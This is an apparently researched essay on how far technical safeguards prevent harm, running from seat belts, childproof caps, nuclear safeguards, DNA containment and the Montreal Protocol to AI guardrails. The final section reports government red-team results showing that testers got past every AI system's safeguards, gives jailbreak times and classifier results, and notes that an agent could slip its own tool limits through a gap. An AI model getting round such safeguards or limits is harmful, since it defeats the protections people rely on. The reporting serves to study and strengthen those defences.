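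Education did not reduce injuries by a comparable amount. *Interventions for preventing injuries in the agricultural industry* (Rautiainen, Lehtola and colleagues, 2008) covers five randomised trials of farm safety education, with 11,565 participants. In the three trials with adults, the trained group had 1.02 times as many injuries as the untrained group, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.20. The ratio in the two trials with children was 1.27, but the interval was too wide to show whether the lessons helped or harmed. Education might still reduce adult injuries by a tenth, but a reduction close to Sweden's looks very unlikely.

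Rautiainen and colleagues also reanalysed the Swedish rules and found that those for new tractors were followed by a long-term decline in deaths, while those for older tractors were followed by an increase relative to the existing trend. Their method looks for a sudden change or a change in the trend around the date of a rule. That suits a rule that takes effect at once, but Swedish farmers kept their tractors for 15 to 20 years, so protection spread slowly. Deaths were already falling when the later rules came in, and a slower decline from a low level can look like a harmful effect. This may explain the result, but it also means the Swedish figures can't show how much each rule contributed.

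Rules for old equipment matter because it stays in use for a long time. According to *An exploration of rollover protective structures (ROPS) rebate program media coverage*, American manufacturers have fitted tractors with rollover protection as standard since 1985, yet overturned tractors are still the leading cause of death in farming there. Many farmers use older tractors, and adding a protective frame to one is slow and expensive. New York has offered rebates since 2006, along with a publicity campaign and a telephone line to help farmers find the right kit, but each owner still has to decide to use them.

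### How an agency counted 613,501 lives

The largest estimate of the benefits of safer technology comes from NHTSA. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Lives saved can't be counted directly, so the model estimates them from the deaths that did occur.

Suppose 1,000 drivers would die in a certain kind of frontal crash in cars with 1960 technology and no belts. NHTSA had estimated from crash records that an energy-absorbing steering column prevents 12.1 per cent of these deaths, which leaves 879. A lap-and-shoulder belt prevents 42 per cent of the remainder, which leaves 510. An air bag prevents 25.3 per cent of those, which leaves 381.

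The model runs this calculation in reverse. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with all three features, it estimates that 1,000 would have died without them, so the features saved 619 lives. The total for each year is the sum of these estimates across all types of crash and vehicle. Removing the features in a different order would not change the total, but it could change how many of the saved lives are attributed to each feature.

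The estimate leaves out several things:

- It does not credit safer roads, better medical care or campaigns against drunk driving.
- It omits technologies that NHTSA had not yet evaluated, and it does not count non-fatal injuries.
- It includes features that carmakers added before a standard required them, or without one, so standards did not cause all of the savings.
- It assumes that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the technology.

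Kahane acknowledges that a much higher death toll might have led the public to demand stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

Vehicle occupant deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012, according to Kahane. In the model, vehicle technology, including the belts that people wore, reduced risk by 56 per cent. For the total to reach 81 per cent, other changes must have cut the remaining risk by about 57 per cent. By this rough comparison, roads, medicine and changes in driving together mattered about as much as vehicle technology.

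### Seat belts needed a law as well

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or about 54 per cent, but they protect only people who wear them. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which need no action from the driver, saved about 80,000 people, and frontal air bags about 43,000.

American carmakers had to put seat belts in every new car from 1968, but in 1984 only about 14 per cent of drivers wore them. That July, the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws that met her conditions by April 1989. Carmakers then funded a campaign for belt laws. New York passed the first one in 1984, and many states followed, but too few of their laws met Dole's conditions to cancel the requirement.

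In New York, belt use rose within months from about one in six drivers to more than half, then fell somewhat. Nationally, it reached about 42 per cent by 1987. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, and attributes this increase, the fastest in the whole period, to the belt laws. Most cars on the road in 1988 had already been there in 1984, so the cars could not have changed enough to explain it.

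The effect of seat belt laws also depended on how police enforced them. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states and found that the laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where police needed another reason to stop the car.

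The lives saved by seat belts can't be correctly divided between the belts and the laws requiring people to wear them. The laws would have saved nobody if cars had no belts, and belts alone would have kept saving only people in the minority who chose to wear them. Much of the largest success of vehicle standards therefore came from combining a device with a control on people.

### Whether people give the safety back

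People who feel safer may take more risks, which is called risk compensation. This is a serious objection to NHTSA's assumption that people drive the same way with or without protection. A driver with a seat belt and a padded dashboard might go faster, and some of the extra danger would fall on pedestrians, whom those features don't protect.

The economist Sam Peltzman made this case in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the new standards. Peltzman used figures from 1947 to 1965, including incomes, speeds, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, to predict the death rate after 1965 without regulation. The actual rate was close to his prediction. He concluded that drivers had cancelled almost all of the benefit, and found signs that fewer occupants and more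 pedestrians were dying.

Kahane's estimates suggest another explanation. In 1972, the last year of Peltzman's data, vehicle technologies prevented only about 5 per cent of potential occupant deaths, because many cars were old and few people wore belts. Peltzman was right that the engineers' estimate of 20 per cent was too high. But a 5 per cent benefit would be hard to detect in a few years of national figures, whether or not drivers had changed their behaviour. Using data up to 1981, the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found that the standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. They also found some evidence of compensation by drivers, but the effect was much smaller than the benefit.

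The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, arguing that each person accepts a certain level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to keep it steady, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. On this view, neither safer cars nor harsher penalties will reduce injuries for long unless people come to want less risk. Wilde therefore favoured rewarding people for staying free of accidents. He also insisted on counting deaths per person, because safer cars may encourage people to travel further.

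Even by that measure, the American figures are evidence against a fixed level of risk. Occupant deaths fell from 28,183 in 1960 to 21,696 in 2012 while the population grew by nearly three-quarters, so deaths per person fell by more than half. Wilde could reply that people accepted less risk as they grew richer, but that reply would fit any result unless someone can measure the accepted level separately.

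Some evidence supports his proposal for rewards. A Swedish company gave groups of drivers money for a shared treat and reduced the amount after each accident they caused. Dyreborg and colleagues report that the odds of an accident fell by 28 per cent, though drivers may also have hidden some accidents to protect the group's money.

### What later studies found on the roads

Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in 1983. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that deaths were then 18 per cent lower than expected among drivers and 25 per cent lower among front-seat passengers. But deaths rose by about 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists, as risk compensation predicts. However, deaths and serious injuries taken together hardly changed among pedestrians, which makes the rise in deaths look more like chance.

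Cohen and Einav had a better test because American states introduced their seat belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced deaths among occupants and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the cars. The benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA's formula implied, but that may not be because belted drivers took more risks, since the riskiest drivers are the slowest to start wearing belts.

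Experiments have found that some drivers compensate for wearing a seat belt by driving faster. Frederick Streff and Scott Geller had people drive go-karts with and without a belt. People who wore a belt throughout drove no faster than those who never wore one, but people who put a belt on halfway through sped up. In the Netherlands, Wiel Janssen found that drivers who normally went without a belt drove slightly faster when he asked them to wear one. Neither study can show how long the change would last or how many deaths it would cause.

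Antilock brakes are a clearer example. They let a driver steer while braking hard, and drivers can feel the difference. Researchers compared Munich taxis with antilock brakes to otherwise similar taxis without them. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and the drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively.

James Hedlund, a former NHTSA official, suggested in *Risky Business* (2000) that whether people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks depends on whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behavior and whether they are free to do so. Drivers rarely notice a collapsible steering column, so they are unlikely to drive faster because of it. Better brakes are noticeable and make it easier to drive fast, which many drivers want to do.

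### The dispute over medicine bottles

Childproof caps provided a test of the same objection in the home. American rules required them on most aspirin from 1972 and on most prescription medicines taken by mouth from 1974. The rules set a performance standard under which at least 80 per cent of small children in a test had to fail to open the package within ten minutes, even after an adult had shown them how, and 90 per cent of adults had to succeed.

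The economist Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that safety caps had not significantly reduced aspirin poisonings. Bottles with these caps accounted for 40 per cent of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 73 per cent in 1978, although their share of sales stayed about the same. Almost half of the aspirin poisonings in 1978 involved bottles left open. Viscusi thought some parents found the caps too awkward to close, while others trusted them too much and stored medicines less carefully.

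He also suspected that parents had become careless with products that had no safety cap. Poisonings from other painkillers had risen, and he attributed about 3,500 extra cases a year to the lulling effect.

This evidence has weaknesses. Families keep medicines for years, so capped bottles would have become more common in homes after 1972 even with steady sales. Painkillers other than aspirin were also becoming more popular, which gave children more chances to swallow them. Most of the poisonings in Viscusi's figures did not kill the child, so the figures are weak evidence about the worst cases.

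Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that ran the packaging rules, studied deaths instead. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), he allowed for changes in medicine use and the general improvement in child safety, and estimated that the caps had reduced the death rate among children under five by up to 45 per cent, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. In 2002 he estimated that caps on aspirin had reduced deaths from that drug by 34 per cent. Rodgers had an interest in the success of his agency's rules, but his estimates include any harm from parents being careless with the same medicines and still show a large benefit.

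Viscusi was right that many people found the caps too hard to use. Adults are more likely to leave a difficult cap off, so a child is more likely to find the bottle open. In 1995 the agency changed the adult test to use people aged 50 to 70, so that makers would have to design caps that older people could open and close.

### How much of the benefit is lost

The best evidence suggests that the share of a device's safety benefit lost to riskier driving varies by device. For seat belts, the share appears to be close to zero, since Cohen and Einav found no significant harm to people outside the cars. For antilock brakes, it seems to be most or all of the benefit.

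Childproof caps fall somewhere in between. If every bottle had a cap that stopped four children in five, as in the test, deaths might fall by about 80 per cent. Rodgers estimated a fall of up to 45 per cent for prescription medicines, or a little over half of that. Some of the shortfall came from bottles sold without a safety cap and caps that adults left off, so parents' false sense of security can explain only part of it.

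Peltzman's claim of almost complete offset is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it is still a good reason to measure a device's effects on everyone, including people the device was not meant to protect.

### Accidents that researchers can count

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidents that happen often. Hospitals record enough needle injuries for researchers to see a change within a year or two, and a single country can have thousands of road deaths a year. Deaths at work are harder to study. Only four of the studies in the Campbell review examined fatal injuries alone, and three that looked at American safety rules found that deaths fell but did not clearly show that the rules caused the decline.

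The problem gets worse as accidents become rarer. If an accident happens on average once in 20 years, there is a 61 per cent chance of a decade without one even with no guardrail. A guardrail that halves the risk raises that chance to 78 per cent, so a decade without an accident is very weak evidence that the guardrail works. Studies like these can show that a frame saves tractor drivers' lives or that a lesson fails to, but they cannot measure protection against a catastrophe that has never happened.

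## When one failure could be a catastrophe

A safer needle or a tractor cab is worth having even if it doesn't prevent every injury. Judging safeguards this way is too lenient for a societal-scale risk in which a single failure could kill millions of people.

### The arithmetic of partial protection

Suppose a guardrail stops 99 per cent of attempts to misuse a technology, and people make 100 attempts. If each successful attempt injures one person, the guardrail cuts the expected number of injuries from 100 to 1. But if a single success is enough for a catastrophe, what matters is the chance that at least one attempt gets through. Each attempt fails with a probability of 0.99, so if the attempts are independent, all 100 fail with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore

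1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The same device that cuts ordinary accidents a hundredfold leaves the catastrophe more likely than not.

| Attempts | Guardrail stops 90% | Guardrail stops 99% | Guardrail stops 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

To bring the chance of a catastrophe down to 1 per cent over 100 attempts, the guardrail would have to stop 99.99 per cent of them. Two guardrails that each stop 99 per cent would together achieve this if they never failed for the same reason. The Therac-25 showed that this is hard to arrange. Controls on people can help by reducing the number of attempts. If background checks cut the number from 100 to ten, the chance of a catastrophe with a single 99 per cent guardrail falls to about 10 per cent.

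The 63 per cent is only an illustration, because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the guardrail has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that everyone can exploit, and otherwise works perfectly. The chance of a catastrophe is then only 1 per cent, but if the flaw exists, every attempt succeeds. Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because people who fail can learn from it and try again, and people who succeed can tell others how, as happened with the videos about stealing Hyundais.

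Gaps in coverage also matter more when a single failure could cause a catastrophe. If nine of ten equally polluting factories fit filters, the filters remove up to nine-tenths of the pollution. But a wrongdoer may need only one supplier of synthetic DNA that doesn't screen its orders.

### Nuclear material and the hope of denaturing

In January 1946 Dean Acheson's committee at the US State Department asked five consultants how countries could prevent atomic energy from leading to atomic war. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, and their best-known member was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They concluded unanimously that a treaty banning the bomb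 would not provide security if it relied on inspectors to enforce it.

The consultants at first tried to make inspection work. But nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the meters. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary police work, and without them the inspectors wouldn't recognise a new way of making bomb material. Countries that feared their neighbours were cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

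The consultants therefore wanted to change what inspectors had to look for. An international authority would own all the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The plan was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants noted that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have come from clay or iron.

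The consultants also hoped to build a guardrail into the material itself. Uranium-235 can explode, but mixing in enough of the heavier uranium-238 makes it unusable in a bomb while still letting it fuel a reactor. The two are chemically identical, so a chemist can't separate them again by chemical means. The consultants called this "denaturing" and thought it would let countries and companies run many reactors with little supervision.

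Some of the public took this to mean that denatured material was safe. On 9 April the State Department (1946) released a correction by 12 scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. A country could reverse denaturing with a smaller version of the wartime separation plants. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had a plant might need only months. Some denatured materials could still be used to make a bomb, though a much weaker one. At best, denaturing gave other countries time to respond.

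Denaturing worked badly for plutonium. The natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. But a weakened atomic explosion can still destroy part of a city, and skilled designers can reduce the problem. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. Denaturing has worked better for uranium. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and nobody can make a practical bomb with less than about 20 per cent. However, centrifuges now do the work of the huge wartime plants in much smaller buildings, and reactor fuel has already been through most of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade.

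International ownership failed for political reasons. The American financier Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. Countries then built their own plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspected many of them. The consultants had thought a similar arrangement hopeless.

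The agency's inspectors measure material, seal containers and check cameras. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, in time for other countries to act. This is difficult at a large plant because small measurement errors can hide large losses. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

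The results have been better than the consultants feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them now. Safeguards deserve some of the credit, as do alliances, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the cost of a bomb programme. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, which led the agency to seek wider powers to look for undeclared ones. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has survived these exceptions because one new nuclear power doesn't automatically cause a war. Once a country has the bomb, though, other countries have to rely on deterrence, which Weinberg admitted was a fragile fix.

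### Bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread a toxin or a cancer gene. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk.

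The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Talbot emphasises in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the risks were hypothetical and that scientists in the field had led the discussion of safety. The guidelines combined physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench up to a sealed room, with biological containment, the use of a host too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Physical containment depends partly on people following procedures, but a weakened host is a guardrail that still works if someone drops a flask.

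The standard for one class of experiments allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to maintain the inserted DNA in tests designed to represent natural conditions. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so even under this limit 10,000 might survive a spill of the whole litre. Combining the limit with laboratory procedures that limited escape gave much stronger containment. If those procedures let out only one bacterium in a million, the expected number of survivors from that litre falls from 10,000 to 0.01.

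Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, developed the best-known weakened strain and named it χ1776, after the approaching bicentennial of American independence. The strain needed the chemical diaminopimelic acid, which the human gut does not supply. Without it, growing cells could not build proper walls, so they burst. Bile also killed them. The work was harder than Curtiss expected because some early versions survived without the chemical by producing a sticky coating, and he had to remove their ability to make it.

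The weaknesses that made χ1776 safe also made it hard to work with. It grew slowly, and traces of detergent left on glassware could kill it. Researchers racing to clone valuable genes had good reason to prefer something easier to use. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

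The rules barely changed for two and a half years, even as evidence accumulated that they were too strict. Volunteers who swallowed the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, usually cleared it within days. When NIH scientists gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, the bacteria almost never caused an infection, although a tiny dose of the virus itself did. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again soon afterwards, so most experiments with K-12 no longer needed a specially weakened strain. By 1994, the guidelines listed K-12 systems among their exemptions (Federal Register, 1994).

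Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research, but that isn't good evidence that χ1776 prevented one, because the later experiments suggest that most of the work was never very dangerous. The episode does show that regulators can start with strict rules and relax them as they learn more, though this causes some delay. The guidelines were binding only on laboratories with NIH money. Companies followed them voluntarily, and if the worst fears had been right, one careless company could have caused a catastrophe.

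### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and don't burn. But their stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

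No single can of hairspray could do much harm. The damage depended on the total amount of chlorine, so every cut in production reduced the harm roughly in proportion. The 1987 treaty could therefore begin with the modest target of halving the production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists soon showed that this was not enough, and governments agreed to a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The world has now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. According to a United Nations assessment published in 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

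Substitutes made this possible. Spray-can makers could switch to other propellants, electronics firms found that they could often clean circuit boards with water, and chemical companies developed new refrigerants. Regulation helped produce these alternatives. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed when they seemed likely again. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. This fits Weinberg's warning that fixes create new problems, though this one was easier to deal with because a working treaty already existed.

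The small number of producers also helped. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could limit production at a small number of factories without persuading consumers to give up their refrigerators.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty to attract CFC business. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so a country outside the treaty would lose members as both customers and suppliers. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

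Some producers still cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The violation lasted several years, but it amounted to only about 4 per cent of the gas's peak emissions in the 1980s, so it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A violation of the same relative size in controls on a deadly pathogen could be a disaster.

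### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but students would work out why and somebody would publish the secret. They might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Soon extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would be destroying cities.

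Much of our protection from crude nuclear bombs depends on the materials being hard to get. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity. He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium.

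Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that draws it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim to have proved this, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

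Bostrom treats harms that accumulate, such as those from greenhouse gases, as a separate case. Governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment. His case for drastic measures rests on technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000. If each tried to destroy a city and governments stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be lost.

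Technical controls would fail in this world because there would be nothing scarce to control. Secrecy would fail because other people would make the same discovery, and threats would not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves what Bostrom calls preventive policing, meaning surveillance good enough to catch people while they are still preparing. His most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

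Governments would also have to build the surveillance system in advance, because a scientist might publish a dangerous result one week and a blogger might explain how to use it the next. Every country would have to take part, since plotters would take refuge in any that refused. Bostrom admits that such a system could make totalitarian rule easy to impose. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its use, and takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

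### Objections to preventive policing

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage over time. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the danger is already rising, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument is about a discovery nobody has made yet. Even experts can misjudge a new technology in advance. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, was sure in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off.

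Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger government because he considers them well known. Hanson's other, more damaging complaint is that people who search the distant future for new benefits of governance should search just as hard for new harms. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be as bad as many of the disasters the surveillance was meant to prevent. If both are unlikely and extreme, it is hard to say which deserves more weight.

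Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that people who claim to act for "humanity" may in practice serve the interests of powerful states. Bostrom's paper gives this warning some support. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else.

The surveillance would also have to meet the standard that ordinary guardrails fail to meet. To bring the expected number of successful attackers down from 8,000 to one, it would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of them. False alarms would be a serious problem too, because software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 8 million people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. The consultants of 1946 pointed out that inspectors can't look for a method they have never heard of. Software that watches billions of people would likewise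 have difficulty detecting a new way to make a weapon.

Repression may also create the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković takes his example from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who has suffered under the Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the worry is plausible. Its importance depends on how many attackers a catastrophe requires. Bostrom assumes that this number could fall anywhere across several orders of magnitude, with each tenfold range about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people reduces that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the range covers three to six orders of magnitude, the risk falls by just 5 to 10 per cent. A police state that doubled the number of willing people would raise the risk by only about as much.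 On Bostrom's assumption, then, deradicalisation is a weak remedy and Ćirković's objection is weaker than it looks.

Ćirković also proposes mapping technologies in advance, so that governments can identify potentially catastrophic ones and prevent their development. This would help where experts can see a danger coming, as biologists thought they could in 1974. But wrongdoers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

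Surveillance of individuals doesn't address every route to disaster either. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim describes how complex societies could collapse through many interacting failures, even if no one invents a dangerous technology or plots to cause harm.

Perhaps the most useful objection is that vulnerability isn't fixed by the laws of nature. Nielsen points out that whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it, which vaccines can improve. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help them do harm. Bostrom also supports this approach, but notes that it can't solve the problem if defence stays much harder than attack. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes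 to people who don't pay for it. He says neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to correct this.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The most important condition for technical controls to work is a bottleneck that everyone has to pass through. Nuclear bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, and CFC users depended on a few factories. Every technical control on Bostrom's imaginary bomb fails because it has no such bottleneck. Some people now propose to control advanced AI through its specialised chips because they see the chips as a similar bottleneck.

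A bottleneck is much easier to control when the people who depend on it have another way to get what they want. Refrigerators still worked after the switch from CFCs. But the weakened bacteria slowed down the scientists who had to use them, and researchers pressed for looser rules. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons had no real substitute for them, although some accepted protection from an ally.

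Outsiders also need a reason to comply. The Montreal Protocol made it expensive to stay out, while the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that did not want federal money. When a single violation could cause a catastrophe, a voluntary rule may provide almost no protection even if nearly everyone follows it.

Standards and guardrails also work better when harm builds slowly enough for people to notice a failure and correct it. Scientists took about six years to find and report the extra CFC-11, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. But inspectors may have only weeks between the theft of plutonium and a finished bomb, and an engineered virus might spread before anyone knew it existed.

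Where some of these conditions are missing, a technical control can still reduce the number of people the police have to stop. If a bottleneck stops 99 per cent of the 8,000 willing attackers and the police catch 99 per cent of the remaining 80, the expected number who succeed is 0.8. That is far better than 80, but there is still about a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Vaccines, air filters and early detection of outbreaks can then limit the harm from an attack that succeeds. If a release that would have killed millions causes only a local outbreak, the harm adds up case by case, so imperfect protection is worth having again.

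## Guardrails in AI systems

With advanced AI, too, governments can try to stop dangerous uses at a bottleneck or limit the harm afterwards. The most obvious bottleneck is the few companies that train the most capable models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training on enormous amounts of text and other data. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and answer customers' requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

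### From the training data to the chip

A developer can add the first guardrail before training by removing documents on, say, making a virus more dangerous, so that the model never learns what they contain. Software has to sort the documents because nobody could read trillions of words. It will miss some dangerous documents and remove some that would have helped a vaccine researcher.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it many examples and rewarding the responses they want. This creates a strong tendency to refuse, but it doesn't make a harmful answer impossible, as the pins on an anaesthetic machine do for connecting the wrong gas.

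A classifier is a separate program, usually smaller than the model, that scores each request and answer and blocks the ones that look dangerous. It works a little like the independent circuits that the Therac-25 lacked, because a flaw in the model doesn't automatically affect the classifier. But if the same company trains both on similar examples, they may fail on the same requests.

Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, searching the web and sending messages. Whoever runs an agent can restrict which files, tools and websites it can access. If these limits have no gaps, they hold whatever the agent tries to do.

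A company can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind, a model for life scientists. This combines a guardrail with a control on people, as the screening of DNA orders does. Finally, chip designers could build limits into the hardware that models run on.

| Guardrail | Who operates it | Who can remove it |
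|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The developer | Anyone who can train the model further on the missing material |
| Training to refuse | The developer | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Classifiers | Whoever hosts the model | The host |
| Limits on tools and networks | Whoever runs the agent | The administrator, or the agent itself if it finds a gap |
| Vetted access | The company that hosts the model | The company; a user may evade it with a false identity |
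| Features in chips | The chip designer, perhaps with a government | The designer, or an owner skilled enough to tamper with the chip |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups most of these measures by purpose: limiting what a model can do, shaping how it behaves, detecting and stopping misuse, and controlling access. For governance, who can remove a measure matters more than its purpose. A company that hosts its own model controls the measures in the first five rows of the table, but it loses control of all of them once it publishes the weights.

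### How long the safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government tests on more than 30 leading systems. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked.

Getting around the guardrails now takes longer for some systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a method that reliably produced forbidden biological information from one leading model, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer. This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it shows what a determined developer can achieve but is weak evidence of what is typical.

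Protection varied widely between subjects and companies. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the Institute (Davies, 2025), reported that getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without annoying ordinary customers.

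In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were not much better at resisting attack. A model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in its resistance. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their models' defences. This is encouraging for standard-setters, because rules can require developers to make that effort.

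Developers have reported large improvements in their own tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried 10,000 computer-generated attacks on one of its models. Adding classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers needed about 24 per cent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. On a service with 100 million ordinary requests a day, that would mean 380,000 extra refusals daily.

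In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version of its guardrail refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, or 50,000 a day on a service that receives 100 million, and added about 1 per cent to the computing needed. However, people who learn from each failed attack are harder to stop than a fixed set of attacks.

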